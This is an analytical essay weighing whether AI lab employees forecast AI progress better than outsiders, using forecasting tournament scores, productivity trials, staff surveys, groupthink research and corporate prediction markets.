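| Academic | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the true chance is q, a forecaster can expect to score:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is luck, which is the same for everyone. The second part is smallest when p equals q, so nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging.

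It takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck, though. If the true chance in the example is 60%, the employee is the better forecaster, with an expected score of 0.28 against 0.33. But the academic still scores better if the model fails, which has a 40% chance of happening. They would have to answer nearly 400 separate questions like this one before luck became an unlikely explanation for the employee's advantage. Studies of AI forecasting have far fewer questions, and one unexpectedly strong model can settle several of them at once.

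### The case against deferring to insiders

*Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that insiders forecast no better than anyone else. News reports had just revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Industry leaders had long assured people that models would keep improving as companies made them bigger. Now many said the way forward was to let models compute for longer before answering. Narayanan and his colleagues saw very little new information that could justify such a sudden change, and concluded that the leaders had been guessing like everyone else.

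They accepted that insiders know how unreleased models perform, but thought this put insiders ahead by "at most a few months", which matters little in a three-year forecast. They saw just as much AI expertise in academia as in industry. They also argued that extrapolating a trend doesn't take deep expertise, and that technical people tend to be overconfident because they neglect business and social factors.

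They also pointed to commercial motives. Ilya Sutskever promoted bigger models while he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money. He began to talk about running out of training data once he had a start-up with much less capital than its rivals. And insiders had a poor record. The main example was that they were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade.

"A few months" was roughly right for most models that labs released in 2025 and early 2026, although the earlier gap for o1 was about ten months. The estimate may no longer be right, because the labs' unreleased models were reportedly far ahead of public ones by November 2026.

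The essay's own forecasts show how well outsiders could do. Narayanan and colleagues expected reasoning models to bring rapid progress in the short term, mainly on problems with clear right answers, such as coding and mathematics. On their test of reproducing the results of research papers, o1-mini scored 24% as an agent, against 38% for an ordinary model. They thought this weakness would be fairly easy to fix, and that fixing it might let AI build complex apps from a single request. Two years later, agents do much of the engineering at the leading labs, and AI's most famous achievements are in mathematics.

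That was good forecasting by three people without access to a lab. They did less well when they compared the new enthusiasm for reinforcement learning with an earlier wave and saw similar limitations. The earlier methods had worked on Atari games but not much beyond games. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. They were writing three months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, and an OpenAI employee could have made the same forecast much earlier.

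### Technical experts and superforecasters

In an early test of AI forecasting, technical knowledge seems to have helped, but it didn't have to come from working at a lab. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised the test, asking people between 2021 and 2023 to predict scores on AI benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), technical experts and superforecasters (generalists who are good at forecasting) both expected too little progress, but the superforecasters were further off. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters still expected too little. Steinhardt's own predictions and the combined predictions of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were among the best calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as predicted.

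In the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

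| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But AI progressed quickly on all four questions, so comparing the two groups favours whichever expected faster progress, whether or not it had good reasons.

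Across all 38 questions that the institute scored, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they tend to expect more from technology, so we should be careful about crediting them with special insight. On green technology, their higher expectations led to larger errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was again larger.

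Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. That supports the view that forecasting AI doesn't take deep expertise, although many of the questions were about slow trends or rare events, where such rules do well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

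The institute sorted participants by field rather than employer. Lab employees were probably a small minority, since the experts came from four fields and many AI experts work at universities. The tournament therefore tested whether technical knowledge helps, but provided little evidence about the value of private information. Its results also give little help in choosing whose long-term forecasts to trust, because accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on the risks by 2100.

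### A panel that includes lab employees

Since June 2025 the institute has run a monthly survey that does include some lab employees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2025) describes how the researchers recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. They identified the industry experts by their contributions to frontier models or their jobs at well-funded AI companies. Participants get the exact terms of each question in advance, and part of their pay depends on how their forecasts score under rules such as Brier's.

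The industry group's forecasts are similar to those of the academics and policy experts, so the group as a whole can't turn out to be much more accurate. But only about a quarter of its members work at leading AI companies, and the institute's reports don't give those employees' forecasts separately.

For example, suppose the 20 employees of leading companies gave an event a 50% chance, and the other 56 industry members gave it 20%, like everyone else on the panel. The industry average would be 28%, so a gap of 30 percentage points would shrink to eight, which is hard to detect among people who disagree as much as these do. The institute could use its existing data to check for a hidden difference by scoring the 20 separately, though so few people would give only a rough answer.

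Private information might have helped with one forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025, the survey's panel predicted the best score that AI would achieve on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

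OpenAI had released that model nine days before the survey closed, so some of its employees must have been using it when the survey opened. An employee who had used it could easily have beaten the rest of the panel on this question without being better at forecasting. The panel's miss was also less dramatic than it looks because there were only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems.

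The second case is harder to explain by secrecy. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

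On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year. If that length doubled only once every eight months, it would reach about six hours by the end of December.

Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos since February, but the company had published the model's test results two weeks before the survey opened. Although outsiders had been told the model was unusually strong, most still expected about one doubling by the end of the year. They could have forecast better by taking the public evidence more seriously.

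Superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected 2030.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems. People had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Answers were similar among superforecasters, the public and every category of expert.

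It happened about a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

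If a proof is enough, the 20% forecast for 2030 scores 0.64, and the 10% forecast for 2027 scores 0.81. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, so they score 0.25 or better.

Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the prize rules more than doubts about AI. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many sceptics on the panel said that this made the earlier dates almost impossible. They also read "substantially assist" narrowly. There is little doubt that AI substantially assisted the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

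His involvement would matter for a stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. That could still be right, even though AI has helped to prove the most famous of the problems.

The panel's written explanations show how deferring to insiders would have affected the forecasts. Many panelists who gave high probabilities cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem and would do so within a year or a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes. Panelists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the remark or dismissed what companies say about themselves.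 One cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away" from AI being able to say anything serious about the problems.

OpenAI's solution came about two months after Hassabis's forecast window closed. He was wrong about which company would release it, but much closer on timing than the president of the Clay institute or the median expert. His remark was public by then, so any outsider who believed him would have benefited from his private information and made a better forecast.

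Private information can't explain much of the panel's error beyond that. The industry professionals gave about the same odds as everyone else. A few may have known of promising work at their own companies, but most could not have known what OpenAI and Anthropic would achieve a year later.

### What lab leaders have predicted

Narayanan and colleagues suggested that someone should systematically analyse ten years of predictions by prominent insiders. The table is a much smaller check. It draws mostly on statements that the Forecasting Research Institute collected to contrast with its panel, so it probably contains more bold predictions than a random sample would. All the predictions in the table come from company leaders or official company statements, and may not reflect what ordinary employees think.

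| Source and date | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | A Millennium problem solved within 12 to 18 months | Solved by another company after 20 months |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
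| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI (artificial general intelligence) probably developed by January 2029 | Open, with no agreed definition |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | True at Anthropic, he says, but too vague to score |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027 | Open, but looking good in mathematics |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment possibly reaching 10–20% within one to five years | Open until May 2030 |
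| Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI perhaps within five to ten years | Open until August 2035 |

Musk's prediction was clearly wrong. In April 2026 the best model that METR had tested could reliably complete only software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, while many people can complete much longer ones.

Only three of the eight predictions have passed their deadlines, and one of those is too vague to score. Altman's prediction may never be settled, because people could still disagree in 2029 about what counts as AGI. Musk and Altman also expressed their confidence in words, and forecasters would disagree about whether "probably" means 55% or 90%. If lab leaders gave percentages and exact conditions, as the panel does, outsiders could check their judgement.

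The panel expected much slower progress than the leaders did. It considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, but changed the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question hadn't asked for the scenario's probability.

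If commercial motives distort the leaders' forecasts, the leaders should err mainly by predicting too much too soon. Musk's error fits that, and so does Hassabis's smaller one. But outside experts, most of whom had no company to promote, made a larger error in the other direction about the same mathematics. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but we can't judge from the motive alone how far to discount it.

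On recent capability questions, outsiders would have forecast more accurately by moving the panel's median some way towards the lab leaders' view. That view may have been useful because the leaders knew more, or because they are habitual optimists and AI progressed quickly. A few years of slower progress would help distinguish these explanations, since only people who knew more would have lowered their forecasts beforehand.

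### Forecasts about the economy

Narayanan and colleagues objected most strongly to deferring to insiders about AI's effects on society, and little that has happened since gives a reason to reject their view. Most predictions about these effects that specify a date haven't come due yet. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. Amodei's unemployment figure implies a far larger shock. Both forecasts could be wrong, and it will probably take until about 2030 to find out.

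The Chicago Fed working paper by Karger and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing insiders and outsiders on economic questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, superforecasters, the public and AI specialists, including 27 AI company employees randomly chosen from research and engineering staff. But most of the results combine these employees with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts", so a distinctive view among the employees could again be hidden.

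Participants predicted annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), first in general and then assuming rapid AI progress. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
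| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

The AI experts gave the same forecast as the economists for the next few years. The largest gap is in the last column, where both groups assumed rapid AI progress. They disagreed about what very capable AI would do to an economy two decades later, which nobody can learn by testing an unreleased model. Across the whole survey, Karger and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement mattered more for long-run economic forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

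The AI experts also disagreed among themselves about how fast AI would improve. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a 17% to 60% chance. In that scenario, AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, able to do about half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.

Self-driving cars show that a technology can work before it has much economic effect. By late 2024 they worked well enough to carry paying passengers, but they provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. The panel's median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. An engineer at a self-driving company would know more than either about how the cars perform, but their share of trips also depends on regulators in each city and on how many accidents the public will tolerate.

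## Experiments on how well practitioners judge their own work

In the best experiment on whether people can tell how much AI helps them, skilled programmers used AI for many hours and were still wrong about whether it saved them time. This gives outsiders some reason to doubt lab employees who say AI has made them several times faster, even though those employees use the newest models all day and judging what AI is doing now should be easier than predicting what it will do in 2030.

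### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. The participants were contributors to large open-source projects, not frontier lab staff. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

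The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug. The tasks took two hours on average.
2. The developer predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording their screen, and reported the time it took.
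5. At the end of the study, the developer estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

Becker and colleagues then fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log(time taken) = a + b × AI + c × log(predicted time without AI) + error

The variable AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, so the percentage change in time due to AI is e^b − 1. The predicted time corrects for difficulty. The tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, so without this correction the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

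The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

People who only read about the study made less accurate predictions. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%, although Becker and colleagues paid them more for accurate answers. The 54 machine learning experts included frontier lab staff and academics, but the paper doesn't give the lab staff's predictions separately.

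The screen recordings suggest how the developers could have missed the slowdown. With AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may well have made the time seem shorter. Developers also complained that the AI didn't know the unwritten conventions of their projects, a kind of tacit knowledge they had built up over five years.

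From experience, the practitioners could tell which tasks suited AI, but not how much time it saved. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest gains, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected smaller gains.

The slowdown is weak evidence about other work. In the summer of 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster at an assigned task, though with a wide margin of error. The lesson for lab employees is that skilled people can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Lab employees know the models better than the developers who were slowed down did, so their error may be smaller, but nobody has measured it in the same way.

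### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the margins of error run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

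METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

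The developers in the first trial could tell which tasks suited AI, so the tasks that people held back from the second were probably those where it helped most. By early 2026, then, AI was likely saving experienced developers time, but METR calls its data "very weak evidence" for how much. The slowdown found in 2025 is out of date. METR did not compare developers' own estimates with the new measurements, so developers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

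A lab could run this trial on its own staff. It would be the most direct test of whether they judge their speed correctly, but employees who no longer write code by hand would presumably be even less willing to go back to it.

### What lab staff say about their productivity

Labs have mostly surveyed their employees instead of running experiments. In a 2025 survey by Anthropic, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the employee's name, which may have made skeptical employees less frank. It also asks people to recall how much they used AI a year earlier.

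By March 2026 the reported gains were far larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what it would have been without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output, though Anthropic says in the model's system card that answers varied widely.

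Anthropic also measured output, and found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts the quantity of code and not its quality. Anthropic also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold figure.

The effect on AI progress is smaller again, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the speed would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. A simple formula shows what these figures imply:

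speed of progress = (productivity gain)^k

If a 40-fold gain in researchers' output doubles the speed of AI progress, k is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. This rough calculation relies on Anthropic's own view of how much researchers' output matters, but it shows how an employee could be right about being four times as productive and still badly overestimate how much faster AI is improving.

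People may also be judging how much faster AI makes them, when the question that matters is how much more valuable it makes them. METR (2026) distinguishes the two. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks by hand. But nobody would have spent three weeks on the website, so the researcher hasn't become nearly four times as valuable. Anthropic's engineers also use AI for some work they wouldn't have spent the time to do by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

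Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. Most were not lab staff, and 37% were academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times. One of these questions was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire as a replacement.

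METR could check few of the answers. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions, but could see the finished work of only two. It was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may do different work, or they may have overreacted to their organisation's earlier trial. METR leans towards a third explanation, that knowing about the trial made their estimates more accurate. If so, a published study that outsiders can also read corrected their judgement in a way that using AI every day had not.

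### Could a model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic has also asked staff whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. Their answers matter more than the productivity figures because the company has used them to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards.

| Model | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 11 put the chance of replacing one within three months below 50%; 5 at first answered otherwise |
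| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 thought it already could; 4 gave a 50% chance after three months of work on its tools |

After the first survey, Anthropic contacted the five people who had rated Opus 4.6 more highly, but not the other eleven. It reported that the five had been using an easier standard or had become more pessimistic on reflection, although one never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this selective follow-up could bias the result towards low risk, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

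METR also objected to the wording. Staff were told that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a more dangerous level, and were asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.

These flaws bias the results in the opposite direction from the flaws in the productivity surveys, so the same employees could overstate how much a model helps them and understate how close it is to replacing them.

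METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field, not on the survey. An outsider with no access to Anthropic's staff could have used much of METR's evidence.

The Mythos survey didn't settle the question either. Only one of the 18 people answered "yes", and even if they were a random sample, the share of all staff who would say the same could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter. Anthropic suspected that the higher answers would have come down if it had discussed them with the respondents, but this time it didn't.

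By September 2026 the company was putting more weight on a test called CoBench. The test gives a model Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic said its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work, and suggested that it had scored lower because it ended its investigations sooner. That explanation may be right, but it also means the company trusted its employees' impressions over its own measurement when the two disagreed.

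In comments included in the same system card, METR suspected that staff had overestimated the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. But METR also relies on staff impressions. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on one strong test result and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

### Guessing which idea will work

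Anthropic says people there still have an advantage in research taste, the sense of which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends. If lab researchers have unusually good taste, they should be able to predict the results of experiments.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two research ideas with the same goal had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The comparison with humans used 45 difficult pairs about language processing and 25 experts in that field. A group of five experts made each prediction, spending a combined total of over 45 minutes on it.

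The experts chose correctly for 22 of the 45 pairs (49%), which is no better than chance. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on earlier results chose correctly for 29 (64%). Luck could explain a difference of seven pairs, but the trained model also reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas, while leading models without that training did no better than chance.

Wen and colleagues' result counts against the belief that general experience in AI lets people recognise a good idea from its description, but it doesn't show that AI researchers have no taste in ideas. The pairs were chosen to be hard, and each expert had about nine minutes to read about somebody else's ideas. A lab researcher normally judges ideas in an area they have worked on for years, often after seeing a small version fail. The experts were also not a sample of lab staff.

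The model was trained on published results, so at least part of this skill doesn't depend on working at a lab. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach with 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. An outsider could build the same tool, but a lab could also train one on its unpublished failures.

Anthropic compared models with its own researchers at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when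 people had chosen badly, the test can show whether models are improving but not how often researchers choose well.

We have to look to behavioural science for a larger study of who predicts experiments best. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 15 different incentives, such as higher pay or a donation to charity. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under each incentive, and asked PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample the same question.

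Experts predicted the actual numbers more accurately than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. Choosing between research ideas is mostly a matter of ranking them. Among the experts, accuracy was unrelated to academic rank, citations or field. DellaVigna and Pope could also use effort, confidence and earlier accuracy to identify a group of non-experts who beat the experts on other questions.

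The average of the experts' predictions beat 96% of the individual ones. If AI research is similar, we would learn more by averaging the views of many lab employees than by listening to the most senior one. But pressing keys is a simple task, and none of the experts had private results to draw on. A lab employee who has seen fifty unpublished experiments might well beat outsiders at predicting the next one.

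### Ten problems that someone had already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are among the hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks these problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved them. Bloom's website listed a problem as open if he didn't personally know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

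GPT-5 had usefully found papers that Bloom didn't know about, but this was a literature search, not new mathematics. Anthropic's staff similarly misjudged how much of the work was the model's own in some early claims about Mythos Preview, which credited the model with a discovery when it had only carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Despite Weil's mistake, the labs were not wrong about AI and mathematics. About a year later, unreleased models helped produce hundreds of new proofs, and then a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model also solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

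People at the labs were wrong about what GPT-5 had done in 2025, but right to be confident about where AI was heading in mathematics. Outsiders could check both, but they can't check an Anthropic employee's claim to be four times as productive because of AI.

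## Group pressure, selection and incentives inside organisations

A thousand employees who agree about AI are more convincing than one, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on collective judgement, says people's errors can become alike because they have had similar experiences and seen similar evidence, or because they have adapted to one another by talking.

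Suppose n people make equally good estimates, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, a hundred employees count for about as much as three independent people, and so do a thousand. So we need to know how a consensus at a lab came about before giving it weight.

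### Janis's theory of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971 to explain disastrous decisions by American leaders, such as the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He thought that members of a close group can want to agree so much that they stop testing the alternatives. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out his model as a chain:

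1. **Conditions.** The group is cohesive, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. The danger grows if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical way of deciding, or its members share a background and ideology. Stress also contributes, for example from an outside threat, recent failures or a moral dilemma.
2. **Symptoms.** Members feel invulnerable, assume that their group is morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, believe that everyone agrees and put pressure on anyone who doesn't. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the group.
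3. **Errors.** The group considers too few options and objectives, and doesn't re-examine either its choice or the options it rejected. It looks for little information, favours whatever fits its plan, and prepares nothing in case the plan fails.

A frontier lab seems to meet several of Janis's conditions for groupthink. Its researchers have similar training, secrecy limits what they can discuss with outsiders, and they are racing against rivals. But Janis was writing about small groups making urgent decisions under severe stress, not thousands of employees forming opinions over several years. Aldag (2022) points out in *Groupthink* that Janis wanted to see practically all of the symptoms, along with the conditions and the errors, before using the label. People who accuse a lab of groupthink usually just mean that its staff agree too readily.

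### What the tests found

Experiments have found little support for the role of cohesion, which is central to Janis's theory. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies and many case studies. In one experiment, Matie Flowers gave teams of students a school staffing problem. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers, and she trained some leaders to invite ideas and others to press for their own solution. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members knew one another made no difference. In another experiment, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends.

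A meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relationship between group cohesion and decision quality, but found hints of harm in large groups held together by personal liking instead of commitment to the task. More recently, the experiments in *In no uncertain terms* also found that cohesion had no effect when there was little uncertainty.

The evidence on leadership and procedures is stronger. Four experiments supported Janis's predictions about leaders, and in one, groups tended to accept a directive leader's solution when the leader stated it early. *In no uncertain terms* suggests, though, that groups made worse decisions when no leader emerged. Groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. When members expected to answer for the result, they found it harder to agree and took fewer risks.

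Janis's complete groupthink model did worst of all. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in a role-playing experiment. The results supported two, and seven of the others came out significantly in the opposite direction. Park concluded that Janis was partly correct, which Aldag considers far too generous.

We can't learn much about a cabinet at war from experiments in which students solve an invented problem. Case studies are flawed too, because their writers usually know the decision ended badly and look for symptoms of groupthink. For example, Esser and a colleague coded statements in the official report on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They found twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it, and the share of groupthink signs rose during the day before the launch. Aldag and Fuller object that the study had no comparison group, and that any group starts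 to converge as it approaches a decision.

For AI labs, this research suggests looking less at how friendly staff are and more at how leaders handle doubts. A lab researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which reports Field's interviews, said that leaders raised worries about the subject "on their own", which is the opposite of suppressing bad news. But a leader who keeps saying that AI may soon improve itself also signals which belief is welcome.

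### Employees betting on their own company

In April 2005, Google began letting its staff bet on questions such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter, or whether a project would finish on time. This was close to a direct test of what employees know about their company's future. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analyses the bets up to September 2007.

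Each quarter, employees received play money called Goobles, which they used to trade shares in the possible answers to each question. A share in the right answer paid one Gooble at the end and the others paid nothing, so a price of 0.46 implied a 46% chance. Anyone who thought the chance was only 20% could expect to profit by buying shares in the other answers. After each quarter, the organisers converted Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total. Of the 6,425 employees with an account, 1,463 traded at least once, and most of those traders had technical jobs.

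*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) reports that prices in companies' internal betting markets were close to how often the events happened, and that the markets forecast better than people whose jobs should have made them experts. For bets on user numbers, an expert such as the product manager for Gmail set the ranges that people could bet on. The expert tried to make each range equally likely, so the ranges implied a forecast of the middle value. On the first day of trading, the markets' average squared error was 27% lower than that of the experts' implied forecasts. Those experts may not have tried very hard, but at Ford, where a professional forecaster predicted weekly car sales, employees' bets still reduced the error by about a quarter, a difference that chance could just about explain.

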